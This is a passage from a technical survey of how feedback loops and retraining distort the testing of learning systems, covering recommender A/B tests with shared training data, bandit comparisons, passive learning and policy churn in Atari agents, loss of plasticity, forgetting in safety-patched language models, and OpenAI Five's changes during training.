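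Feedback through retraining has been studied less. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) argues that a test that generally ranks versions correctly can still approve a replacement that stops being an improvement once its deployment has changed the world around it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) follows a model through repeated retraining in a partly simulated experiment using student data. The model predicts who will do well, students with low predictions are more likely to get extra support, the support changes their results, and the model is retrained on those results. The analysis uses the known rule for assigning support and a record of who received it, much as reweighting uses logged probabilities. But it also uses 2,000 new results from every round of deployment, which engineers would not have when deciding whether to deploy the first version.

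## Recommendation algorithms tested on shared training data

Unlike a log, an A/B test provides results that the new version has actually produced. For software that doesn't learn, the difference between the two groups is usually a fair estimate of what a full release would change. But recommendation algorithms often keep learning during the test, and companies commonly train both versions on data pooled from all users, so each version learns partly from what the other showed people. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

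Suppose a video site's old algorithm regularly shows clips by unknown uploaders to find out who likes them, while a new algorithm shows only clips that already have a good record. During the test, the new algorithm can recommend clips that did well under the old one, without showing its own users the failures. It gets better results, so the site releases it to everybody. Then no algorithm tries out new clips.

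### How the bias arises

Brennan and colleagues model each user's result, such as the time spent watching, as a sum of three parts:

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) × M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

zᵢ is 1 if user i has the new algorithm and 0 if they have the old one. β is the quality of the algorithm itself, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is the gain from each item. The last part adds up what the algorithm has learned from every user j. The weight wᵢⱼ is large if data about j help the algorithm serve i, for instance because the two like the same films. γ(1, 0), or γ₁₀, is the value to the new algorithm of data that the old one gathered, and γ₁₁, γ₀₁ and γ₀₀ are defined the same way. A user's result therefore depends on every user's assignment.

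To keep the algebra short, let each user's weights add up to 1, and ignore what the algorithm learns about users from their own data. Moving everyone from the old algorithm to the new one would change the average result by

full effect = (β₁ − β₀) + M(δ₁ − δ₀) + γ₁₁ − γ₀₀.

In a test with half the users in each group, half the pooled data come from each algorithm, so the difference between the groups is

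test result = (β₁ − β₀) + M(δ₁ − δ₀) + (γ₁₁ + γ₁₀)/2 − (γ₀₁ + γ₀₀)/2.

Subtracting the full effect from the test result gives the bias:

bias = (γ₀₀ − γ₁₁ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁)/2.

If data from a given algorithm are equally useful to both learners, with value γ₁ for the new algorithm's data and γ₀ for the old one's, the bias is γ₀ − γ₁. The test therefore favours whichever algorithm gathers the less useful data.

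A large enough bias can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. Suppose the new algorithm performs better by 1 when both algorithms have the same data, but the data it generates add only 2 to the performance of any algorithm trained on them, while the old algorithm's data add 5. In the test, both groups learn from the same pool, so the quality of the pool cancels out and the test measures only the direct effect, +1. A full release also replaces the old algorithm's data with the new algorithm's, so the total effect is 1 + 2 − 5 = −2.

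Giving the new algorithm more users doesn't correct the comparison. The table sets β₀ at 0 and leaves out the size of the catalogue.

| Share of users with the new algorithm | Their average result | Average result with the old algorithm | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |

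At every stage of a rollout, users of the new algorithm are better off by 1 than other users, but the service as a whole gets worse. Only the last column shows this decline.

The bias can also make a test understate an algorithm's benefit. If the two data values were swapped, the test would still report +1, but a full release would gain 1 + 5 − 2 = 4. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming company Roblox, argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that tests often err in this direction. They describe a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that represent items in a feed. The company launched it in two phases. Each time, the test before launch found no significant effect, but analysis afterward found a gain. Changes to ranking formulas also gained more after launch than in testing. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and don't explain how they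 measured the later gains, so other causes are hard to rule out. They suggest that creators may have redrawn their thumbnails to suit the new format once it was in general use. If so, shared training data were only part of the problem, because creators had little reason to adapt during the test, when few people saw the format.

### A simulation and a test across countries

To see how large the bias can get, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods. Ten new items appeared in each period, so there were always some about which the algorithms knew little. Users gave extra credit to items near the top of their list, could choose each item only once, and chose nothing if no item on offer beat the median item. For the first ten periods all recommendations were random. Then the simulation split the users between two of four algorithms:

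- an oracle that always recommended what the user would like best;
- a random recommender;
- a filter that recommended items similar to the user's earlier choices;
- a filter that recommended what similar users had chosen.

The researchers measured take-up, the rate at which users chose an item. To find an algorithm's true take-up, they ran it in both groups at once.

Most ordinary tests with shared data gave biased results, and in the worst cases they exaggerated an algorithm's take-up by nearly ten times. The bias usually shrank as the algorithm got a larger share of the users. Brennan and colleagues infer that the algorithm had been benefiting from its competitor's exploration, since a larger share leaves less data from the competitor. The benefit can be one-sided. For example, a random recommender learns nothing from shared data, but a learning algorithm can learn from the random recommender's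 trials of items it might never have shown itself.

They also analysed a test on a real service, a large global recommender. The new version promoted recently published content, and the company assigned whole countries to it, hoping that people would mostly share tastes with others in their own country. In countries that kept the old version, consumption of recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. In the treated countries, such overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if the new version's discoveries were reaching the old version through the training data. Such a leak would also make the test understate the promotion's effect on viewing of recent content, because that viewing rose in the comparison group too.

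The analysis compares each country before and during the test. The company did not randomise how much any two countries' tastes overlapped, so countries with similar tastes may have changed together for some other reason. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the before-and-after design is not fully rigorous evidence that better-separated clusters reduce the bias.

### Keeping the groups apart

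The obvious remedy is to stop sharing training data, as in a data-diverted test, where each version trains only on data from its own users. A user-corpus co-diverted test also divides the items, so that each group of users chooses from its own part of the catalogue. A cluster-randomised test still pools the data but assigns whole groups of similar users to the same version, as in the country test, so that most of the data relevant to a user come from that user's version. The model predicts a result for each design in the sign-reversal example, where the right answer is −2.

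| Design | Reported effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1 | None, but the sign is wrong |
| Separate data, half the users in each group | −0.5 | Each version has half the data |
| Separate data and items, half in each group | −0.5 | Each version also has half the catalogue |
| Clusters, with a fifth of the learning weight crossing between them | −1.4 | Far fewer independent units to compare |

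Separate data give 1 + (2 − 5)/2 = −0.5 because each version learns from half as many users, which halves the difference in the value of their data. Smaller groups increase the error. If each version had a tenth of the users and the rest took no part, the result would be 1 + 0.1 × (2 − 5) = +0.7, which has the wrong sign again. Unequal groups cause a different error. Suppose both algorithms gather data worth 5, so that the new one is better by 1. If it has only 10 per cent of the users, a data-diverted test gives 1 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −3, and the company rejects an improvement. These figures assume that the value of data is proportional to their quantity. With diminishing returns, the errors would be smaller.

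Keeping each group's data separate also takes more resources. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out that a social network would have to count likes separately for each group and train separate neural networks to interpret posts. Companies often run many tests in parallel, which multiplies the work. Alternating the whole service between versions, as Lyft did, avoids dividing the users but lets effects carry over, as when a user sees a product under one version and buys it under the other.

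Dividing the items also distorts the result, because an algorithm that makes good use of a large catalogue loses that advantage when it has only half the items. In the example, if the new algorithm's entire advantage of 1 came from this, the result of the co-diverted test would be −1 instead of −0.5, which happens to be closer to the truth because the two errors partly cancel. The design is most useful when engineers want to know what happens to the items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) measures how many items find an audience after an algorithm has tried them out, which an ordinary test cannot measure because both groups draw on the same items. It gives 5 per cent of users 5 per cent of the catalogue, so that the amount of exploration per item is the same as it would be in a full release. In practice, the two proportions can differ. The system in *Online Matching* (2023) divided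 roughly ten million fresh videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6 per cent of the traffic.

Clusters avoid the shortage of data and items, and their remaining bias is proportional to the weight that crosses between clusters, but they make estimates less precise. Brennan and colleagues roughly estimate that the random error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster. With 10,000 users in each cluster, the error could be up to 100 times as large as with one user per cluster, though it would reach that limit only if everyone in a cluster behaved alike.

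All three designs reduced the bias when the simulated users had clearly distinct tastes. Dividing both users and items generally worked best, and clusters worked least well, but this order depended on which algorithms were competing and how sharply tastes differed. In one comparison, the co-diverted test gave the most biased estimate of an algorithm's take-up. The best design therefore depends partly on facts about the new algorithm that the test is meant to discover.

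### Weighting the shared data

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes training both versions on all the data but weighting the records differently for each. The method resembles the reweighting of Bing's logs, except that here the weights are used to train the models. Because the probabilities haven't been recorded, an additional model estimates the probability e that each record came from the new version's group. If a share p of users has the new version, the record gets a weight of e/p in training the new version and (1 − e)/(1 − p) in training the old one.

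Suppose each version has 500 users. The new version shows 300 long videos and 200 short ones, and the old version shows 200 long and 300 short. The new version supplied 60 per cent of the long videos in the pool but 50 per cent of all the videos, so each long video gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the new version is trained. Each short video gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weights add up to 600 for long videos and 400 for short ones, which matches the mix in the new version's own data while using all 1,000 records. Si proves that among all weights that restore the right mix, these have the smallest average square, so they should add the least noise.

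He tested the method on a simulated video site that ranked videos by a formula combining the predicted chance of finishing a video with the predicted viewing time. The change reduced the weight on finishing from 10 to 9. He ran each test 100 times with 1.28 million users. The table shows the results for the share of short videos that the site recommended, with half the users in each group. The last column comes from separate tests in which both groups had the same formula, so every significant difference was a false alarm. A well-calibrated test would give false alarms 5 per cent of the time.

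| Training during the test | Average error (percentage points) | Spread between repeated tests (percentage points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Tests using shared data gave results that varied very little but were consistently wrong. Freezing the models was little better, because it removed the effects of learning, which the test should have included. Tests using separate data were nearly right on average, but any single test could be far off. When only 20 per cent of users had the new formula, the average error with separate data grew to −1.9 points, while the weighted method's error stayed at 0.2.

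The false alarms occur because two models trained on different data diverge even if their designs are identical, while the usual significance test counts only the variation between users. With separate data, the test estimated a standard error of about 0.1 points when the real spread was 1.5. Weighting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, although its false-alarm rate for viewing time was only 9 per cent. Teams that divide their data therefore need another way to estimate chance variation, and Brennan and colleagues suggest measuring it in tests that compare a version with itself.

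Weighted training still requires two models, and Si reports results only from simulations. Like the reweighting of Bing's logs, the method cannot make up for scarce or missing records, and it does not account for creators who will adapt only after a full release.

A cruder alternative is to discard the most misleading records. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) study a company that bids for advertising space and gets a record only when it wins the auction. Their filter lets the new version train on a record from the old one only if the new version would have ranked the same ad highly and bid nearly as much. In a simulation, they compared each trained model with a reference model trained only on data from the new version handling all the traffic. The strictest ad filter kept 22 per cent of the old version's records, and the resulting model was closer to the reference than the one trained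 on separate data in all ten runs. The model trained on shared data without the filter was about 13 times further from the reference than the filtered one.

The live test was less conclusive. To build the reference, the researchers had to give the new version all of one advertiser's traffic on one exchange for two days. A test normally lets a company postpone this step, and the researchers could afford it only because so little revenue was at stake. They then compared five frozen models for three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 20.02 for a model trained with a filter on bids, 9.73 for the model trained on shared data and 10.74 for the model trained on separate data. The confidence intervals were wide, and all of them overlapped the reference's. The bid filter came closest to the reference here but had made practically no difference in the simulation,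 so a team cannot assume that a setting that worked elsewhere will suit its own system.

### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A company may not need an accurate estimate of a change's effect if its test still shows which algorithm is better. Li and colleagues study when tests do this, using bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality and learn only about the option they choose. In their example, a platform recommends cleaning companies and sees each customer's rating.

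Suppose one company satisfies 80 per cent of its customers and another satisfies 20 per cent. A greedy algorithm tries each once, then always recommends the one with the better average. With probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, the good company's first customer is unhappy and the bad company's first customer is happy. The good company's average is then zero, and the bad company's average can never fall to zero, so the algorithm never recommends the good company again. Ties after the first two ratings can lead to the same result.

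An exploring algorithm avoids this by continuing to try both companies occasionally. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method, adds a bonus to the average rating of any company with few ratings. If the two algorithms share their ratings, UCB's ratings soon correct the greedy algorithm's mistake. The greedy algorithm then makes good recommendations without doing any experiments of its own, so it looks better than UCB.

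Li and colleagues prove that this reversal is severe in terms of regret, the shortfall compared with always recommending the best option. Running alone, the greedy algorithm has an expected regret proportional to the number of users, T. With shared data, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test lasts, while UCB's still grows in proportion to log T. A longer test therefore increases both the greedy algorithm's apparent lead and the disadvantage it would have if the platform released it to everyone.

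A test with shared data correctly identifies the better algorithm when the other is worse because it explores too much. The worse algorithm still runs needless experiments, and its own users get worse recommendations as a result. Li and colleagues prove this for two common families of exploring algorithms. In simulations of two UCB algorithms, the better one won more often when they shared data than when each ran separately, probably because both learned from the same lucky or unlucky ratings.

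The proofs assume that all users have the same tastes and that recommendations don't change them. Personalisation could weaken the bias, since a model trained separately for each user would learn little from other users' data. Li and colleagues conjecture that no test design identifies the better algorithm in every case.

Engineers seldom know beforehand whether an algorithm explores too little or too much, so Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for staged rollouts. If the average over all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the sign-reversal example, the average falls from 5 to 4 by the halfway stage, early enough to stop the rollout. Zheng and Zhao instead recommend checking whether the gap between the two groups changes with the share of traffic, but in that example the gap is always 1. The gap would change only if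 an algorithm's data were more useful to one learner than to the other.

A gradual rollout may give its warning late. When Li and colleagues simulated replacing UCB with the greedy algorithm, total regret jumped only once the greedy algorithm had about 96 per cent of the traffic, because until then UCB's few users generated enough exploration data for both algorithms. A rollout that went from 50 per cent straight to 100 would have given no warning before the full release. The simulation also started each stage with no data, whereas a real service keeps its old data, so a greedy algorithm could benefit from UCB's earlier discoveries for some time after UCB was removed. The stages of a rollout also happen at different times, so a fall in the average may be seasonal. A team could check this by keeping a small group of users on the old algorithm, with its own separate data, throughout the rollout,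 although that group's model would have less data to learn from.

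## Laboratory experiments on delayed and indirect effects of changes

In the tests with shared data, a greedy algorithm looked good because it could learn from a competitor's exploration. But an agent that learns only from another agent's experience can do much worse than the agent that gathered it. Such effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens during a test in a live product, but in a laboratory researchers can copy a learner exactly, control the data each copy receives, and repeat the run many times.

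### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play Atari video games. Each agent used a network to estimate, from the screen, how many points would follow from each possible move. It usually made the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one. The active agent in each pair played the game and learned from the results. The passive agent had the same design and trained on the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order, but played only during tests. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled where the pair went learned to see properly.

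The passive agents generally failed to learn the games, although their partners learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different moves in more than 75 per cent of situations, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of those games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

The main cause seems to be that a passive agent can't test its own mistaken estimates. Suppose an agent estimates that jumping will earn 12 points and that the best move will earn 10, but jumping earns only 3. An active agent jumps, gets 3 points and lowers its estimate. A passive agent has to wait for its partner to jump, which the partner rarely does because its estimate is already more accurate. The passive agent therefore keeps the error and jumps whenever the researchers test it.

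Ostrovski and colleagues also tested other explanations. These networks learn partly from their own estimates of what will happen next, so one error can lead to more. When they trained the passive network on the active network's estimates, it stopped overestimating, but the gap between the two networks' scores narrowed only a little. Extra training on the same data made the passive networks worse. The passive networks did better when the active network made more random moves, much as Bing's random multipliers made its logs more useful.

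In a stricter version, the researchers trained one agent, froze it, and made a copy with identical weights. The frozen agent kept playing while the copy trained on those games. The copy therefore began as a good player, and its data came from an agent that played exactly as it did at the start. In all but the easiest games, its play still deteriorated quickly. This also happened when the copy learned only to predict the points that the frozen agent went on to score. Its predictions became more accurate on the frozen agent's games while its own play collapsed, so an engineer who monitored only the error on logged data would have seen an improvement.

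In a variation, both agents played and the passive one trained on a mixture of their data. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture was the passive agent's own data, and disappeared when half was.

In the earlier cases, the feedback loop made forecasts wrong. Here it also corrects the learner's errors, so a test that cuts the loop can make a system look worse than it would be in use. Teams run roughly this experiment when they train a candidate in the background on data from the version in service, or when they pool data during a staged rollout. A version that serves 5 per cent of users supplies about 5 per cent of its own training data, which is less than any share that Ostrovski and colleagues reported as helpful. The comparison is loose because most of their detailed tests used four games and one type of agent, and because a small error in a game leads to unfamiliar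 situations in which the agent makes more errors. An advertising system that treats each page separately may be less fragile.

A short test could have revealed the copied agent's collapse, as long as the agent played during the test. A short test would be less reliable for a system with a large store of past data. Giving the passive agent a larger store mostly delayed its decline, so it could have passed an early test and failed later.

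### Policy churn

Even when an agent learns from its own play, each update can change its behaviour in situations that the update didn't involve. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in Atari agents. The researchers gave an agent's network and a copy from one update earlier the same situations from the agent's memory, and counted how often their preferred moves differed. The moves differed in about 9 per cent of situations for one agent, although each of its updates used only 32 remembered moves, and in about 6 per cent for another agent with a different network and training method.

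Before publication, more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original method, guessed how many updates it would take to change an agent's preferred move in 10 per cent of situations. Their median guess was 1,000, but it takes about one. Over 10 million updates, an agent changes its preferred move about a million times in the average situation. By comparison, a network learning to read handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times over its whole training.

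Behaviour changes in this way because the network uses the same weights in every situation. Suppose it computes the value of moving left as w × x, where x describes the screen. In situation A, x is 1, and in situation B it is 0.9. With w = 1, moving left in B is worth 0.9 and moving right is worth 0.92, so the agent prefers right. The agent then moves left in A, scores more than the network predicted, and raises w to 1.05. Moving left in B is now worth 0.945, so the agent prefers left there, although it has learned nothing new about B. If the agent kept a separate table entry for each situation, changing the entry for A would not affect B.

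Schaul and colleagues tested which parts of training cause churn. Churn remained high when they fixed the source of the data, so the feedback loop isn't the main cause. It fell when they used a method that widens the gap between the best move and the others, since a small shift is then less likely to change which move ranks first. It also fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model, even though a linear model shares weights too. They conclude that churn probably needs both a deep network, in which one update can affect every situation, and noisy updates, such as those from small batches.

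Much of this change has no effect on the score, because in many situations the choice of move makes little difference. In Pong, the preferred move still changed in about 5 per cent of situations per update after the agent had stopped improving. A stable score therefore doesn't mean that the agent will keep doing the same thing in a particular situation. If engineers recorded an agent's preferred moves in 1,000 typical situations, about 90 could be different after the next update. When a particular action matters for safety, they would need to test more than one checkpoint.

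Churn was also useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many moves and so gets varied data to learn from. The researchers tested this by removing the deliberate random moves, by making the agent act on an older copy of its network, and by doing both.

| Network that chooses the moves | 1% random moves | No random moves after the first 2% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Normal performance | Still good in many games |
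| Older copy, renewed every 120,000 frames | Sometimes worse | Collapse in most games |

A team that tested each change separately might well have approved both, because in many games the agent needed only one of the two sources of variety. This is another case of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. A change meant to make an agent more consistent can also deprive it of the data it needs. However, renewing the acting copy only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the agent needed much less churn than it had.

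An engineer can easily detect churn with a short test that compares two successive checkpoints on the same inputs. The collapse in the lower right of the table is harder to detect, because the engineer has to test the two changes together and train for long enough to see the effect of the missing data.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) later examined how churn builds up. It separates churn in a network's estimates from churn in the agent's choice of moves, and argues that the two amplify each other and bias later updates. These results come from reinforcement learning and may not carry over to language models. Schaul and colleagues found signs of high churn in some agents that learn their choice of moves more directly, but no large churn in a preliminary test on handwritten digits. Most of a language model's training resembles the digit task more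 than the Atari games, since the model learns to predict given text, but training from rewards could behave differently.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also perform well for a long time while gradually losing its plasticity, or ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained on long sequences of tasks learned the later tasks as well as the early ones.

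Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures. The researchers then tested it on 200 new pictures and moved on to another pair. The tasks were no harder later in the sequence, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. They compared the network with a linear network, a much simpler model that can only add up weighted pixel values and started afresh with each task. In two other tests, a network had to recognise a growing number of classes from CIFAR-100, another set of pictures, and a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk.

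| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | Up to 88% correct | About as good as the linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th task |
| CIFAR-100, with five classes added at a time | Better than a network trained from scratch | 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch, at 100 classes |
| Ant on a floor whose friction changes every 2 million steps | Walks well until the first change | Gets worse with successive changes |
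| Ant on a floor with constant friction | Improves for about 3 million steps | Fails in every episode after 20 million steps |

On the floor with constant friction, the robot's data changed only through the feedback loop. Someone who watched only the first 3 million of this run's 50 million steps would have seen steady progress and had no reason to predict a collapse.

Many of the networks' units, which combine signals from the previous layer, stopped responding to almost all inputs. Others became too similar to one another, and in many runs the weights kept growing. A unit that almost never responds contributes little to the output, and ordinary training may not revive it, so the network has fewer working units for learning the next task.

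In tests by Dohare and colleagues, some standard techniques for training networks well made the loss of plasticity worse. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and which they describe as one of the techniques needed for good performance on CIFAR-100. The others were Adam, a popular routine for computing training steps, and Dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks trained with some step sizes did well on the first two ImageNet tasks but much worse later, eventually falling below the linear network. A team that chose its settings on a few tasks could therefore have picked some of the worst ones for a long run.

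Penalising large weights worked better in many cases. On ImageNet, it let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It also helped the ant robot, but made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

The researchers' own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing units that the network hardly uses. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

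1. It makes an ordinary update, adjusting the weights to reduce the error.
2. It adds one to each unit's age and revises the unit's usefulness score, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer:

   new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output) × (total size of its outgoing weights)

3. In each layer, it counts the units older than a set age, multiplies their number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
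4. When the total passes 1, it takes the least useful of those units and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights, age and score to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

In the CIFAR-100 network, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000. Each step added at most 0.00512 to the running total of units to replace, so the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network has learned, and the next layer starts to use it only after further training. Its score also starts at zero, so without a minimum age for replacement, the algorithm would immediately replace it.

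Continual backpropagation kept accuracy high on ImageNet and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also kept a simulated ant robot walking well. Without the penalty, the robot's results depended heavily on the exact settings. Continual backpropagation is a structural change with a very small direct effect, since it replaces only a few little-used units at first. A team running a short A/B test might therefore find no benefit and reject it.

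A short test would not reveal the loss of plasticity either. Dohare and colleagues say that the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and accuracy often rises before it falls. Engineers can look for early signs by counting silent units or tracking the size of the weights. These signs appeared together with the loss, but engineers can't use them to predict when performance will fall. A rising count of silent units is mainly a reason to run a longer test.

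In 2024 the researchers considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) has since tested smaller models of the same general design, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers. The models learned from text in several languages and were tested on a Vietnamese task kept out of that training. Models of all sizes lost some plasticity. Larger models lost it later, but the delay grew more slowly than the size of the model. If the delay grew with the square root of size, for example, it would be less than five times as long for a model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 314 million.

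The loss also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training. A company therefore can't assume that avoiding abrupt changes in its data will protect its model. But the largest model in the study was small by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The problem also matters less to a company that periodically trains a new model from scratch than to one that keeps updating the same weights for years.

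### Catastrophic forgetting in a patched language model

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities after training on something else. It happens because the new task uses many of the same weights as the old one, and nothing in the new data penalises changes that damage the old ability. Loss of plasticity is a failure to learn the next task, so passing a test for one of these problems does not rule out the other. Dohare and colleagues kept the old classes in the CIFAR-100 training data so that forgetting would not confound their results.

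In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) encountered forgetting when they tried to fix several safety problems in Llama-2-7B, an older Meta language model. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a patch, a set of 50 numerical vectors placed before the user's text. The patch works somewhat like a written instruction, except that training chooses the numbers directly. It has about 200,000 parameters, 0.003 per cent as many as the model. The researchers first trained the patched model to imitate a safer model's answers, then to prefer those answers to the original model's.

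They dealt with three risks in turn: toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. In one version, they trained on one risk after another. In the stacked version, they kept the earlier patches fixed and added new ones. They also tried averaging the parameters of three separately trained patches. The table shows the results after all three stages.

| Version | Prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests handled safely |
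|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Trained in sequence | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Average of three patches | 99% | 56% | 8% |

The patch for toxicity alone cut the toxicity score from 100 per cent to 43 per cent, but after training in sequence on the other two risks, the score rose back to 85 per cent. Arif and colleagues measure forgetting as the score after later training minus the score just after the original fix, which is 42 percentage points here. Only 15 points of the original 57-point improvement remained.

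In the stacked version, the toxicity patch stayed fixed, so later training could not have overwritten it, but the model produced toxic replies to even more of the prompts. The later patches probably changed how the model responded to the earlier one, much as a new instruction can weaken the effect of an old one. Averaging failed for a different reason, since numbers that work in three separate patches need not work when combined.

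A separate test with two patches shows how much their order can matter. The researchers trained one patch to reduce toxicity and another to reduce gender bias, then placed both before the user's text. Without a patch, 34 per cent of sentences contained gendered words. The bias patch alone cut this to 0.8 per cent. Adding the toxicity patch before it raised the figure to 5.6 per cent, and adding it after raised the figure to 28 per cent, which undid most of the improvement. Neither order produced any toxic replies in the test, so a team that checked only for toxicity would not have noticed the difference.

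The exact amount of forgetting is uncertain. Across the paper's tests, the toxicity patch alone left between 0 and 43 per cent of prompts with a toxic reply. The three-stage experiment used one model, and automatic tools scored the replies. Arif and colleagues also describe replay, which mixes examples from earlier risks into later training, but their three-stage results don't separate its effect from that of training in sequence. The model's own weights never changed, so the experiment can't show how much a model would forget if engineers retrained them. It does show that a language model can lose an earlier safety improvement even when its own weights don't change. Removing the patches would restore the original model, including its three original problems.

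A short test could have revealed this forgetting immediately. The three sets of test prompts contain only 341 prompts, and the toxicity set can be run again after each new patch. A team that tested only the latest fix would have seen 94 or 100 per cent of harmful requests handled safely and might have released it. But rerunning old tests detects losses only in abilities that somebody thought to test. If the system keeps learning after release, the team also has to repeat those tests at intervals, because later updates can undo a fix that still worked on release day.

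## OpenAI Five: altering a network during ten months of training

The laboratory experiments mostly tested one change at a time. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, went through more than twenty structural changes in a single training run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019.

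In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. Because it trained on its own games, a change to the network also changed the opponents it would learn from. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

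### What the team changed

The team altered the agent about every two weeks. Sometimes the researchers wanted a different network or better inputs. They had also started with a simplified game and kept adding parts of the full one. Valve, the game's producer, occasionally released new versions, which the agent had to play to face human opponents. The table shows some of the changes.

| Date | Change | Parameters afterwards (millions) |
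|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Training starts | 43.4 |
| August 2018 | Main memory layer doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units | 156.7 |
| September 2018 | More heroes | 156.8 |
| November 2018 | A new item, the Divine Rapier | 156.2 |
| December 2018 | Game version 7.20, with a changed map and new items | 157.7 |
| April 2019 | Game version 7.21 | 158.5 |

The researchers wrote the reward function at the start and made only minor changes to its list of rewarded events. But they did change how the five heroes shared the rewards, through a setting called team spirit. Each hero received

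reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average,

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. With τ at 1, all five get 2. The team raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the run. It also lengthened the period over which the agent weighed future rewards, from 60 seconds to 840.

Another change was how often the machines playing the games sent their data for training. At first, they sent it only when a game had finished, by which time it could be several hours old. Updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after about every 30 seconds of play. In small tests of early training, learning slowed significantly even when the data was only a few minutes old, or about eight versions of the network out of date.

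Testing learning settings in separate runs of this size was too expensive, so the team experimented on the main run and reversed the changes that failed. In the last few days before a tournament in August 2018, it tried a series of learning rates, and the agent lost both its games at the tournament. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure is not the best way to choose such settings. Because of restarts and reversals, the ten months contained only 180 days of training.

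Restarting after every change would have been much slower. The team later took two months to train an agent from scratch on the final design, so twenty restarts would have taken 40 months. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. They also kept the trained agent so they could test features that matter only in skilled play. Continuing its training let them move to a new game version eight days before the match with OG.

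The agent kept improving through the changes. OpenAI reported that the version that played the champions won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version from the August tournament.

### Adding parts without changing the outputs

The team called its procedure surgery. The altered agent was supposed to play as well as the old one from its first game after each surgery. When only the inside of the network changed, the team could also require the new network to give every move the same probability as before in every situation. To add units to an ordinary layer, the team copied all the old weights and gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as continual backpropagation does when it replaces a unit. The random incoming weights made the new units respond differently from one another.

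The weights for a new input, such as a timer showing when certain creatures would next appear, also started at zero. This approach is related to Net2Net, a method from 2016 that splits existing units into copies. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses Net2Net as its main baseline for widening a network.

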